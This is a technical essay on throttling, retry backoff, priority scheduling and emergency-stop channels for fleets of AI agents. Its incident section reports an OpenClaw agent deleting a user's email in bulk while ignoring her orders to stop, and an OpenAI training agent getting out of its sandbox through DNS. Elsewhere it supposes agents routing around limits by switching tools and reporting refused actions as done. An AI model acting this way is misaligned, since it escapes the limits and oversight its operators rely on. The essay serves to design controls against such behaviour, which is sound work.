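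This account of the weaknesses is based on the documentation, and installed code may behave differently. The toolkit is in public preview, and NuGet, the package repository for Microsoft's .NET platform, lists version 4.0.0 of the .NET edition, dated 29 May 2026, twelve days after the draft specification. A builder can check the installed version in a few minutes. One test is to empty an agent's bucket, change its ring and count how many more actions get through. Another is to send 100 requests under 100 names. A third is to limit the table to ten buckets and rotate among eleven agents.

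### Retry storms

Agents often retry refused requests. Suppose 50 agents call a service at the same moment, and the service accepts ten requests a second. Ten succeed. If the other 40 all retry one second later, only ten more succeed. Doubling the wait after each refusal, known as exponential backoff, gives the service time to recover, but the agents still retry at the same time. They try again 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds after the first call, so the service receives 150 requests for 50 pieces of work, yet is idle most of the time.

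Adding a random wait, called jitter, spreads out the retries. If each of the 40 refused agents retries at a random moment in the next ten seconds, about four requests arrive each second and nearly all the agents succeed on their second try. The range of waits has to be wide enough for the number of agents waiting. If the same 40 agents retried within one second, they would still exceed the limit by a factor of four.

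Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HIVEMIND*, describe a scheduler that sits between agents and a model provider and retries failed requests on the agents' behalf. Before retry number k (counting from zero), it waits for

min(maximum, base × 2^k + a random time between 0 and base)

If the base is one second, the fifth retry comes after 16 to 17 seconds, so requests that failed together are retried within a second of each other. Once the doubled wait exceeds the maximum, the random part disappears and they all wait the same time. The same happens when the provider specifies a waiting time, because HiveMind adds no random delay to it. HiveMind can tolerate this because its retries pass through a gate that limits how many run at once. A builder who put the formula into 50 separate agents would have no such gate, and would do better to choose a random time between zero and the doubled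 wait and to add a random delay to any time the provider specifies.

Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If the agent's software, the gateway and the library that contacts the service each try three times, one request can become 27. Only one layer should retry, and it should give up after a fixed number of attempts. Whether it retries should also depend on the type of failure. Trying again is safe after a rate-limit refusal because the action has not happened, but if the connection broke, the action may have gone through, and a second attempt could send the same payment twice.

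### Asking agents to slow down

Backpressure means telling callers to slow down before the system has to refuse them. When an agent has used more than 80% of its bucket, Microsoft's web limiter adds a warning and the number of permits left to its replies. When it refuses a request, it returns error 429 and the number of seconds to wait. These messages can reduce refusals only if the agent's software reads them and delays its next request. A runaway script may ignore them, so the system still needs the limit.

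The toolkit's combined example loses some of this information. When the internal limiter refuses a request, the agent receives error 403, "Action denied", with no waiting time, the same response as for a forbidden action. The example also terminates an agent after more than ten refusals, and appears to count them over the whole life of its bucket. If an agent's software retried ten times a second, the agent would be terminated in about a second, but an agent that slightly exceeded its limit once an hour would also be terminated, after eleven hours. Counting only refusals from the past minute would distinguish these cases better.

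HiveMind enforces backpressure itself by changing how many requests it lets through at once. The method comes from TCP, which controls the flow of most internet traffic. At each update, the scheduler raises the cap on simultaneous requests by 0.5 if the average response time is at or below a target. It halves the cap if the average exceeds the target or a request fails. A cap of five would drop to 2.5 after one error and need five good updates to recover. A few long model replies could also push the average above the target and slow every agent down, even without congestion.

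If at least half of the last 20 requests fail, HiveMind's circuit breaker refuses all requests for ten seconds, then lets one through as a test. HiveMind also tracks the provider's limits and pauses agents shortly before they reach those limits.

### Testing HiveMind

The project began with a failure on 15 April 2026, when Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 Claude Code agents through one network proxy with one Anthropic key. Three agents failed after using about 45,000 tokens each, two from broken connections and one from a server error. The team believes starting the agents five seconds apart would have kept all 11 running, but did not test this. None of the three errors was a rate-limit refusal, and the proxy may have been at fault.

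For the main tests, the team built a mock provider with adjustable rate limits, delays and random errors. Simulated agents made a series of calls and failed at the first error they could not recover from. The team ran seven scenarios with and without HiveMind.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Agents lost without HiveMind | Agents lost with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
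| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10, with delay spikes | 60 | None | 100% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison favors HiveMind because the agents running without it failed on errors that HiveMind would have retried. The team argues, plausibly, that a central scheduler works better than letting each agent retry separately, which would cause retry storms. However, the team did not test agents that retried separately with random waits, so the results cannot show how much the central scheduler adds.

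The team also switched off parts of HiveMind in the 11-agent scenario. Seven agents died without retries, and one died without backpressure. None died when the team removed only the cap on simultaneous requests or only the rate-limit tracking. With the cap as the only part running, nine died. Retrying therefore accounts for most of the benefit in this test.

The complete system lost no agents in this experiment but lost two of 11 in the main test of the same scenario. That gap is larger than the apparent effect of backpressure, so small differences here mean little. The team blames random errors for the remaining losses in the two scenarios that included such errors, but HiveMind also lost 10% of agents in two scenarios without them, and the paper does not explain why.

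The team tested HiveMind with real models by running ten agents at a time on two local model servers. One agent failed in an early run when a server disconnected, and the team added that error to the list that HiveMind retries. In later runs no agent failed with or without HiveMind, because the servers queued the requests themselves. Those runs show that the scheduler adds less than 3 milliseconds to a request, but they don't show that it prevents failures at a commercial provider.

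### How agents react to a refusal

HiveMind's tests cover calls to the model. When a provider refuses such a call, the model doesn't run, so the agent's software decides what happens next. After a refused tool call, the model itself may wait, repeat the call, try another tool or give the job to a sub-agent. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often agents take each of these actions after a rate-limit refusal.

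A builder can test how an agent responds to refusals before deployment by refusing, say, one tool call in ten in a test environment and recording what the agent does next. Only half the refusals could include a waiting time, to see whether the agent uses it. The log should also show whether the agent ever reports a refused action as done.

The results would affect how the builder sets up the gateway. If agents repeat calls immediately, the software should enforce the wait itself. If they switch tools to get the same effect, the limit should cover that effect, whichever tool produces it. For example, an agent that has reached its limit on the email tool may write a script that sends mail, and only a limit on all outgoing mail would cover both the tool and the script.

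## Deciding which traffic goes first when capacity runs short

Even when every agent stays within its limit, a gateway can receive more actions than it can carry out at once. A scheduling rule then determines which actions wait. The rule matters little while queues are short, but in a burst it can determine whether a stop signal waits ten milliseconds or ten seconds.

### Scheduling rules

First-come-first-served is the simplest rule and treats every class alike. Its weakness, according to *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025), is head-of-line blocking, in which a long job at the front delays the short jobs behind it. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) reports an extreme case from OpenClaw, where a user's message waited more than six hours because background tasks occupied every slot.

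Under strict priority, the gateway always takes the most urgent waiting request. Requests in the lowest class run only when nothing else is waiting, so they may never run.

Weighted sharing gives each class or agent a fixed proportion of the turns, so even the lowest class makes progress, though it may be slow. If the gateway takes one action from each agent in turn, an agent with 4,000 queued actions delays the others no more than an agent with 40.

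Reserved capacity sets aside some of the gateway's time for one class. This leaves less for the other classes to share, but the reservation cannot starve them.

Preemption means interrupting work in progress. It suits work that can resume where it left off, such as a long search, but not a half-finished payment. *The M/G/1 priority system*, a set of notes on queueing, makes the same point about factories, where interrupting a machine might destroy the product. The lowest class waits as it does under strict priority, and its work also gets interrupted.

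The table compares these rules for the gateway in the earlier example. Each of the 50 agents has 20 actions waiting, each action takes 10 milliseconds, and a stop signal arrives last.

| Rule | Longest wait for the stop signal | Effect on the lowest class |
|---|---|---|
| First-come-first-served | 10 seconds | Waits as long as everyone else |
| Strict priority | 10 milliseconds | May never run |
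| Weighted sharing, with one turn each for the 50 agents and for stop signals | 0.5 seconds | Keeps its share |
| Reserved capacity, with one slot in 20 for stop signals | 0.2 seconds | Loses up to 5% of capacity |
| Strict priority with preemption | Almost none | May never run, and loses work that cannot resume |

### Average waits with two classes

For strict priority without preemption, queueing theory gives the average wait of each class. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the standard result. If class 1 is stop signals and class 2 is ordinary actions, then

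W1 = R / (1 − ρ1)

W2 = R / ((1 − ρ1)(1 − ρ1 − ρ2))

W1 and W2 are the average times that requests in each class wait before the gateway starts on them. ρ1 and ρ2 are the fractions of the gateway's time that each class takes up, calculated as the class's arrivals per second times its average service time in seconds. R is the average time left on the gateway's current work when a new request arrives, counted as zero if the gateway is idle. It equals half the sum, over both classes, of arrivals per second times the average of the squared service time. The formulas assume a single server, random arrivals, and a total load ρ1 + ρ2 below 1.

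A stop signal waits for the action in progress and any stop signals already queued, so W1 = R + ρ1W1. An ordinary action waits for the action in progress, everything already queued in both classes, and any stop signals that arrive while it waits, so W2 = R + ρ1W1 + ρ2W2 + ρ1W2. Solving these equations for W1 and W2 gives the formulas.

Suppose 1 stop signal and 94 ordinary actions arrive each second, and each takes exactly 10 milliseconds. Then ρ1 is 0.01, ρ2 is 0.94, and R is ½ × 95 × 0.01² seconds, or 4.75 milliseconds. A stop signal waits 4.75/0.99, or about 4.8 milliseconds. An ordinary action waits 4.75/(0.99 × 0.05), or about 96 milliseconds. Without priority, both would wait 4.75/0.05, or 95 milliseconds. Priority cuts the stop signal's wait by 95% and adds about one millisecond to each ordinary action's wait.

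Priority adds little delay for the other requests only because the top class is small. Virtamo also proves a conservation law, under which the load-weighted total of the waits, ρ1W1 + ρ2W2, stays the same whichever class goes first. Priority therefore shifts waiting from one class to another without reducing the total. If half of the 95 requests were in the top class, they would wait 9 milliseconds and the other half would wait 181. If all of them were in the top class, each would wait 95 milliseconds, the same as without priority.

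Long actions delay stop signals more than their share of the load suggests, because R depends on the square of the time each action takes. Suppose the gateway handles 89 short actions a second instead of 94, plus one five-second action every 100 seconds. It is exactly as busy as before, but the average wait for a stop signal rises from 4.8 to about 131 milliseconds, and a signal can wait almost five seconds. Preemption would solve this. So would splitting long jobs into short ones, which is how some networks let urgent packets through, according to Virtamo. For example, a gateway could treat a mailing to 500 people as 500 separate actions, so that it could process a stop signal between any two.

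### Why priority matters most when there is a backlog

In the steady traffic above, giving a stop signal priority makes it arrive 90 milliseconds sooner, which hardly matters if the people responsible took 35 seconds to notice the problem and respond.

If all 50 agents burst at once, a stop signal in the common queue waits about ten seconds behind 1,000 actions. Because the agents' allowances together refill as fast as the gateway can process actions, the queue may not shrink, and a signal sent five minutes later could still wait ten seconds. With strict priority, the signal would wait only for the action in progress, which takes at most 10 milliseconds.

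The formulas don't apply here, because ordinary actions alone take up all the gateway's time and the wait has no steady average. They still show why priority becomes more valuable as load increases. The formula for the ordinary wait divides by 1 − ρ1 − ρ2, which approaches zero as the gateway fills up, while the formula for the stop signal's wait divides by 1 − ρ1, which barely changes. *Semantic Scheduling for LLM Inference* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated model servers. As simultaneous requests increased, the most urgent ones waited much longer under first-come-first-served and shortest-job-first scheduling, and they waited least under a scheduler that ranked requests by urgency.

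Reserving capacity also protects a stop signal in a backlog, but it can delay other traffic the rest of the time. If the gateway keeps 5 of its 100 slots a second for stop signals and leaves them idle when there are none, the 94 ordinary actions share 95 slots, and their average wait rises from 96 milliseconds to about half a second. The gateway can avoid most of the added delay by letting ordinary actions use the idle slots, if it can take them back immediately.

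### Starvation

A class starves when it waits indefinitely because more urgent work keeps arriving. In Virtamo's model, once the total load exceeds capacity, the queues of every class below some level grow without limit. Customer chats that fill the gateway all day would leave an overnight report unfinished, which may be acceptable. But if the builder also put audit logs in the lowest class, the gateway would stop writing them during the kind of burst that somebody will later need to investigate.

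Rules that favour short jobs can starve long ones in the same way. *Justitia* (2025) tested this by submitting one large summarising agent and then a small agent every second. When the server always chose the job with the least work left, the large agent took longer and longer to finish as more small ones arrived. Under *Justitia*'s fair scheduler, the delay levelled off however many small agents arrived.

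Another remedy is ageing, which promotes requests that have waited too long. *Chimera* (2026), a scheduler for model servers, counts the consecutive rounds in which the server has passed over each request. Once the count exceeds a threshold, the request moves ahead of all normal requests, whatever their priority.

That last feature could delay stop signals. If the gateway used this rule with a threshold of 100 rounds, about one second into the burst it would promote all the actions still waiting. A new stop signal would then rank below them until it too had waited about a second. A builder who uses ageing should therefore rank stop signals above promoted requests.

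She combined ageing with a feedback queue, in which new tasks start at the top and drop to lower levels as they use more time. A stop signal would need a separate level above the queue, since it would otherwise compete with every new task. She compared her combined design with simpler rules in a simulation of 280 turns by ten agents, where a turn is one message and its reply. One turn in ten hung, meaning it stopped making progress but kept its slot.

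| Result for 280 turns | First-come-first-served | Strict priority | AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time that 95% of turns stayed within | 640 seconds | 659 seconds | 323 seconds |
| Turns that starved | 274 | 220 | 0 |
| Turns delayed more than 30 seconds | 277 | 238 | 269 |
| Hung turns that kept their slots too long | 29 | 29 | 7 |

Strict priority helped little because hung turns kept their slots. AgentRM retries or ends turns that have hung for more than 30 seconds, which probably explains most of its advantage, though the simulation assumed that half of those retries would succeed. AgentRM also prevented starvation, but the system was still slow, with 269 of the 280 turns waiting more than 30 seconds. According to its abstract, AgentRM eliminated hung turns, but seven remained in this test. Every action should have a time limit, because the order of the queue doesn't matter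 if no slot ever becomes free.

### Priority inversion

Urgent work can also get stuck behind less urgent work that holds something it needs. Engineers call this priority inversion, and the best-known case occurred on NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft in 1997. As Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes it, a low-priority task that gathered weather data sometimes held a lock that a top-priority task needed. Medium-priority tasks, such as communications, then interrupted the weather task before it could release the lock. The top-priority task therefore had to wait for the medium-priority ones, and the computer kept resetting itself.

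Reeves explains in *Priority Inversion* how his team reproduced the fault on Earth in less than 18 hours. The team fixed it by switching on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task that holds a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. Jones and Reeves (1997) credit the method to a 1990 paper by Lui Sha, Raj Rajkumar and John Lehoczky. The team had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it then. It appeared only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were busy, and data rates on Mars were higher than anyone had tested.

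The same thing could happen in many parts of an agent system. A stop signal might reach the front of the gateway's queue, but the gateway's request to revoke the agent's access might then wait behind ordinary requests at the credential service. Or the stop handler might need to update a record that a slow logging job has locked. In model servers, *Semantic Scheduling for LLM Inference* warns of inversion between the stage that reads a prompt and the stage that writes the reply, where a request that goes first in one stage may still wait behind less urgent requests in the other.

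Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* warns about servers that call each other while handling a request. If ten requests occupy all ten of a server's slots, and each is waiting for another request to the same server, none of them can finish. It suggests putting the secondary requests in a higher class or exempting them from the limits. For a stop signal, the builder should trace every service, lock and database the signal depends on, and check that each one gives the signal the same priority.

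### Google's criticality levels

Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter in its book on running large services, describes four levels of criticality that software attaches to each request.

| Level | Use |
|---|---|
| CRITICAL_PLUS | Requests whose failure would seriously affect users |
| CRITICAL | The default for production jobs, whose failure users would notice |
| SHEDDABLE_PLUS | The default for batch jobs, which can try again minutes or hours later |
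| SHEDDABLE | Requests that can often fail in part and occasionally fail altogether |

Google uses these levels mainly to decide which requests to refuse, not which to serve first. When a customer exceeds its quota, a server refuses requests at one level only if it is already refusing all requests at lower levels. An overloaded server also starts refusing lower-level requests sooner. Refusing requests early keeps queues short, which helps the requests that remain.

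By default, a request gets the same criticality level as the request that caused it, which prevents the kind of inversion in the credential example. Google sets the level as close as possible to the user, so that every service further down the chain of calls uses the same one. For an agent, that would mean setting it in the program that starts the task. The builder should set the level explicitly, because an agent that runs as an ordinary production job would otherwise get the second-highest one.

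The client, the software that sends requests, also uses the priority levels. When servers refuse a large share of its recent requests, it starts rejecting some new ones before they reach the network. It keeps a separate count for each level. With one combined count, refusals of an agent's ordinary actions could cause the operator's own client to discard a stop signal.

Google treats importance and speed as separate properties. Search suggestions must arrive quickly to be useful, but losing them does little harm. A monthly payroll run can wait an hour but must not be lost. A stop signal must arrive quickly and must not be lost, so a scheme that ranks traffic by only one of these properties may handle it badly.

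### Priority levels in Kubernetes

Kubernetes combines most of these scheduling rules in its API server, which receives the commands to start, change or delete programs. The server can process only a limited number of requests at once. According to the documentation for version 1.35, Kubernetes divides this capacity, measured in seats, among priority levels in proportion to shares that the administrator sets. A request that needs more work can take several seats. When a level has no seats left, the server either queues further requests at that level or rejects them with error 429.

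Levels with idle seats can lend them to busy levels. If a level has ten seats and may lend half of them, its limit can temporarily fall to five. Kubernetes adjusts these loans periodically, so an urgent request may arrive before the seats come back. A level that carries stop signals should therefore lend few seats or none.

Within a level, the server shares turns among "flows", which it can separate by user. Fifty agents that log in under one username count as a single flow, which protects other users from the fleet but does not protect the agents from each other. Giving each agent its own username protects the agents from each other but lets the fleet crowd out other users. To save memory, the server assigns each flow a few queues from a common set, so a light flow can be crowded out if heavy flows fill all of its queues. If each flow gets 12 of 32 queues, the chance that a given light flow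 is crowded out is negligible with one heavy flow but 99% with sixteen. If each flow gets 8 of 128, the chance with sixteen heavy flows is less than 3%. Settings that contain one faulty agent may therefore fail when many malfunction at once.

Kubernetes exempts one priority level from limits, and the server carries out that level's requests immediately. By default, the level covers the administrators' group, system:masters. The exemption is there so that a badly configured limit cannot lock everyone out of the server.

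The suggested settings put programs running on the cluster, which would include most agents, in a priority level called workload-low. Commands that ordinary users type go into another, called global-default. If an administrator sends a command to delete a runaway agent, it is exempt from the limits and goes straight through. An ordinary user's command has to compete with the other traffic in global-default, though not with the agents. The limits also don't apply to an agent that has an administrator's credentials, or to some long-running requests, such as remote command execution, which an agent might use heavily.

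Administrators can exempt other traffic. One example in the Kubernetes documentation is health checks, which other requests can crowd out. According to the documentation, however, exempting them could let a hostile party send an unlimited number. The same trade-off applies to stop signals. Later sections cover whether stop signals should be exempt and how to handle a flood of exempt messages.

### A token reserve for recovery

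Capacity can also run short within a single task, when an agent uses up its budget. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reserves 10% of each task's token budget for recovery. If the budget is a million tokens, the agent can use 900,000 for ordinary work and the other 100,000 to recover if it uses those up, gets stuck in a loop or hits a temporary fault. Nothing can refill the reserve, and each task gets at most three recovery attempts.

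The team tested this design on customer-service tasks under three attacks that waste tokens. The first planted text that accumulated in the agent's history, the second returned oversized tool results, and the third sent false timeout errors.

| Attack | Tasks completed without recovery | Tasks completed with recovery | Share of reserve used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating text | 21% | 58% | 39% |
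| Oversized tool results | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Recovery more than doubled the completion rate in two of the three attacks. But much of this improvement came from repairing interruptions that the system's own budgets had caused. Agents without those budgets completed about as many tasks in most settings, although they used far more tokens. With the largest tool results, the complete system used 77% fewer tokens than they did.

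The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the reserve, because part of the gain could come from recovery giving the agent a fresh history without the suspect text. The low average use of the reserve does not mean that 10% is too much, since some tasks may have used all of theirs while others used none.

Chen and colleagues designed the reserve for finishing tasks, but a shutdown routine could use a similar one. If the routine needs a model to summarise unfinished work or decide which steps to undo, it will need tokens when the agent may have none left. A shutdown routine that works without a model doesn't need these tokens.

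### Paid priority at model providers

Ansari lists priority and flex tiers among OpenAI's service options, and these tiers rank requests by what the customer pays. A paid tier can shorten the wait for a model's reply, but it gives no priority to a stop signal at the gateway. It may even make a runaway agent more dangerous, because faster replies let the agent act sooner.

Paid priority is more useful for a monitor that relies on a model to spot trouble. Suppose an agent on a fast tier acts every two seconds, while its monitor uses a cheap tier and takes a minute to reply. The agent can take 30 actions before the monitor has judged the first. The monitor should be on a tier at least as fast as the agent's, or the gateway should hold risky actions until the monitor replies.

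A builder should also find out what the provider does when demand exceeds the paid allowance. If the provider refuses the request, it returns an error. If it serves the request at the standard tier instead, the reply looks normal but may arrive late, and this downgrade is most likely when many agents are busy at once. The monitor's software should record how long each reply takes, and which tier served it if the provider reports one, and alert someone when either changes. If a reply does not arrive in time, the gateway should block the risky action or pause the agent.

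## Deciding whether stop signals should bypass the limits

Moving a stop signal to the front of the gateway's queue helps only if the queue is delaying it. In three incidents between 2024 and 2026, software kept running for minutes or hours after someone noticed a problem, and congestion caused the delay in only one.

### Three slow stops

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier messages with a shorter version that left out her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting email in bulk. Yue typed "Do not do that" from her phone at 6:01 pm,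 "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it.

OpenClaw's developer replied that the word "stop" by itself aborts a run. Yue never sent that word by itself. Requiring an exact match keeps a message such as "stop my newspaper subscription" from halting the agent, but somebody watching their inbox disappear is unlikely to remember the exact command. A stop button can't be triggered by an ordinary message and doesn't require the user to remember a command.

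If the software doesn't recognise a message as a command, it passes the message to the model as conversation. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes several ways of doing this. In the default mode, the model sees the message only after the tool calls in progress have finished, so a message sent while a script is deleting email in a loop waits until the loop ends. In another mode, the message waits until the entire run ends, by which time Yue's inbox could have been empty. An older mode aborts the run as soon as a message arrives. The default has changed between versions, so the software may have handled her messages differently in February.

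Exempting Yue's orders to stop from every limit would have changed nothing, because they were not stuck behind other traffic. OpenClaw lets 20 messages queue in a session by default, and her screenshot shows four. In a busier chat, the cap could matter. When a queue of messages held for later is full, OpenClaw by default drops the oldest and keeps a summary of them, while another setting rejects the newest. An order to stop might then reach the model only as a brief mention in a summary, or not reach it at all.

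Congestion delayed OpenAI's recovery from an outage on 11 December 2024. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* reports that the company deployed a new service to collect measurements from its Kubernetes clusters. The service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's API servers, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. Thousands of machines sent these requests at once, and the API servers in most of the large clusters failed. Alerts went off at 3:13 pm, and engineers had found the cause by 3:16. They needed to remove the new service, but the command to remove it had to go through the servers that the service had overloaded. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after engineers found the cause.

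OpenAI's engineers regained access by shrinking the clusters, adding API servers and blocking network access to the administrative interface to keep out new resource-intensive requests. Afterwards OpenAI promised "break-glass" access, an emergency route that would let engineers reach the API servers in any circumstances.

OpenAI does not say whether its engineers' commands had Kubernetes' default exemption for administrators, but the exemption might not have been enough. It lets a command skip the queue, but a server that has run out of memory or processor time still cannot carry the command out, so the engineers also needed spare capacity.

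The third incident took place at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. An agent in training had to identify a blog's author. Its environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the agent found it could reach an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Teknofilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno* reports that the first outside reply came at 9:50, a top-priority alert followed at 10:02, a person confirmed three minutes later that they were looking at it, and somebody stopped the run by hand at 12:34. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. By the company's own account, quoted by NDTV, the run's failure to do so led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

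None of the accounts mentions a queue or an overloaded system. The automatic stop failed, and then people were unsure what to do, although OpenAI already had a rule for this situation. A month earlier, it had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expected its teams to pause an activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Unless the reviewers had already dismissed the alert, the run should have stopped by about 10:32.

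### The case for an exemption

Emergencies and congestion tend to happen together. In December 2024, for example, the same faulty service caused the outage and blocked its repair. An operator is therefore most likely to need a stop signal when the queue is longest, such as during the ten-second backlog in the 50-agent example.

Genuine stop signals are also rare and take little of the gateway's time. At 10 milliseconds each, stopping all 50 agents one by one takes half a second. Even if an operator did that every day, the signals would use about one part in 170,000 of the gateway's capacity, so limiting them would free almost no capacity for other requests.

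The ordinary limits can also refuse a stop signal outright. Suppose the gateway counts the signal against the bucket of the agent it is meant to stop. A runaway agent has emptied its bucket, so each new permit goes to whichever request arrives next. If the agent sends 500 requests a second and the bucket gains 2 permits a second, an operator who tries once a second has about a 1 in 250 chance each time and needs four minutes on average to get through. Counting the signal against the operator's own bucket is better, but with the same settings (r = 2 and b = 20), an operator with 50 agents to stop could stop 20 at once and would need another 15 seconds to stop the other 30.

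### Emergency stops on machinery

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the stop to be available at all times and to override all the machine's other functions. The stop must not disable other protections, such as a means of freeing someone who is trapped. It stays in force until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted.

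IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 halts the machine but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

Permission to act is an agent's nearest equivalent to a machine's power supply. Revoking the agent's credentials at once resembles category 0, and letting it finish a payment before revoking them resembles category 1. Pausing an agent that keeps its credentials is closer to category 2, which the machinery standard would not count as an emergency stop. Messages asking the model to stop, like Yue's, are weaker still because they work only if the model complies.

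The reset rule is easy to apply to agents. An exemption should cover orders to stop but not orders to resume, which can wait in the queue and need more checks. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop supplements guards and other safety measures and never replaces them. Likewise, a fast stop channel doesn't justify raising an agent's limits, since the limits determine how much the agent can do before anyone uses the channel.

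The override rule is harder to copy for AI agents, because a stop signal on a network can come from anywhere, including a faulty program, and a single one may halt every agent a company runs. An emergency stop button has to be pressed at the machine, and a mistaken press usually halts one machine or one production line.

### The case against an unlimited exemption

If stop signals bypass the limits, an attacker can forge any number of them, and a faulty monitor can send them without limit. The exempt class also tends to grow. Somebody will want to add health checks to it, then audit logs, then an important customer's requests, and each case will sound reasonable. As the class grows, its priority helps stop signals less because they have to compete with more exempt traffic.

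Making agents easier to stop also means more false stops. If a monitor raises one false alarm in every 1,000 hours of an agent's work, 50 agents running day and night will average 1.2 false stops a day between them. That may be acceptable if each one wastes an hour of sorting email, but not if it ruins a training run that has been going for a week.

The strongest objection is that an exemption shortens only the delivery of the stop order, while detecting a problem and deciding what to do also take time. In August 2026 OpenAI was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and allowed another 30 minutes for review. Its newer stop system can add 35 seconds. Over those 3,635 seconds, an agent with r = 2 and b = 20 could take 7,290 actions, and ten more seconds in a queue would allow it another 20.

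The same ten seconds matter much more with a fast automatic monitor. If software detects the fault and decides to stop the agent within one second, the agent can take 22 actions when the stop order arrives immediately and 42 when the order waits ten seconds in the queue. A company that relies on people reading alerts to stop its agents should fix that first. Once the decision is automated, the queue is most of what remains to be fixed.

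These objections don't justify making stop signals compete with the agents' own traffic. The first two are to a path with no limit of its own, and the third is about priorities. A builder should exempt stop signals from the agents' limits, reserve capacity for them, and give them a separate limit high enough to stop the whole fleet at once.

### Six ways to deliver a stop

There are several ways to do this, and some avoid the queue altogether. The table gives the delay for each of six methods on the example gateway, except for the 35-second figure, which comes from OpenAI's system. Each delay is the time from the order to stop until the agent can no longer start anything new. With any of the six, actions already queued or running may continue after that.

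| Design | Longest delay | During an outage | Cost of false stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption at the gateway | 10 milliseconds, while signals are few | Fails if the gateway cannot receive signals | Interrupted work, with no cap on how many agents |
| Reserved channel for 5 signals a second | 0.2 seconds for one agent, 10 seconds for 50 stopped one by one | Fails if the gateway cannot receive signals | Interrupted work, for at most 5 agents a second |
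| Out-of-band kill | Seconds from a ready connection, minutes if somebody has to get to a machine | Works if it shares nothing with the failed system | Highest, because unfinished work may be lost |
| Refusal at a chokepoint | 35 seconds | Stops everyone, if it fails closed | A wait for permission, but one fault can halt everyone |
| 30-second lease | 30 seconds | Stops everyone within 30 seconds | A wait for renewal, but late renewals can halt everyone |
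| Cutting the rate to almost nothing | Until the new setting takes effect, then a trickle | Leaves the old limit in force | Low, since the agent only slows down |

At five signals a second, the reserved channel needs ten seconds to stop all 50 agents individually, which is as long as the backlog it was meant to bypass. A single order to stop the whole fleet solves this. Such an order also does more harm if sent by mistake, so it needs stricter checks than an order to stop one agent.

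Full exemption and the reserved channel both work only if the gateway can receive the stop signal. If the whole gateway crashes, the agents can't act through it either, so little harm follows. More harm can follow if the part that receives orders fails while the part that carries out actions keeps running. OpenAI's clusters behaved somewhat like this in December 2024. The machines that served customers could run largely without the API servers, and stored DNS records kept services going for about 20 minutes after they could no longer look up new ones. This helped customers, but if those machines had been carrying out a runaway agent's actions, nobody could have given the usual order to stop it during those 20 minutes.

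An out-of-band kill covers that case, but only if it is fully separate. OpenAI found that its services relied on the API servers to find one another's addresses. An emergency tool that looked up addresses the same way would have failed too. A tool that needs the company's usual login page or chat program also fails if the outage has taken those down. A builder should list every step between the operator and the agent's machine and remove whatever the ordinary path also uses. Yue's only out-of-band route was the computer's own keyboard. For anyone who may be away from the desk, the route should work from a phone, with the address and credentials already stored on it.

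### OpenAI's Control Room

The most detailed public example of refusal at a chokepoint is Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026. The announcement, reproduced in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026), describes a central system that tracks every job that uses a model in the company's research infrastructure and can pause or stop any of these jobs. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) sets out the steps.

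1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the job is safe to run) and gives it an ID.
2. The job attaches the ID to every request it sends to an inference engine, the system that runs the model.
3. Before answering, the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If it may, the engine generates the output and sends it back.
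4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends an order to Control Room, which marks the ID as stopped.
5. The job's own code keeps running and can go on asking for output. At the next check Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses the request.

The refusal applies to every engine and every model that the job uses, so the job can't escape by switching to another.

The 35 seconds is the longest time between the stop order reaching Control Room and the job being unable to continue. OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, which stores recent approvals because there would otherwise be too many checks. If an approval were good for 35 seconds and a job sent an engine 100 requests a second, the engine would need one check for every 3,500 requests. However, an approval issued just before the stop order remains valid until it expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the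 delay to zero, but the published accounts don't explain how. One way would be to keep the cache but notify every engine as soon as somebody stops a job. If a notice got lost, the old approval would still expire.

In this design the stop order travels separately from the job's own traffic, so a runaway job that sends more requests gets more refusals but cannot delay the order. Congestion could still delay it at Control Room, which answers permission checks for the whole research infrastructure. Anyone who copies the design should therefore have the central service process stop orders before permission checks.

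Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down or somebody disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it is back. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that this rule already covered all research jobs with frontier models in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. An attacker therefore cannot keep a job running by disabling Control Room, but anybody who can disable it can halt the company's research. An accident like the one of December 2024 could also halt it.

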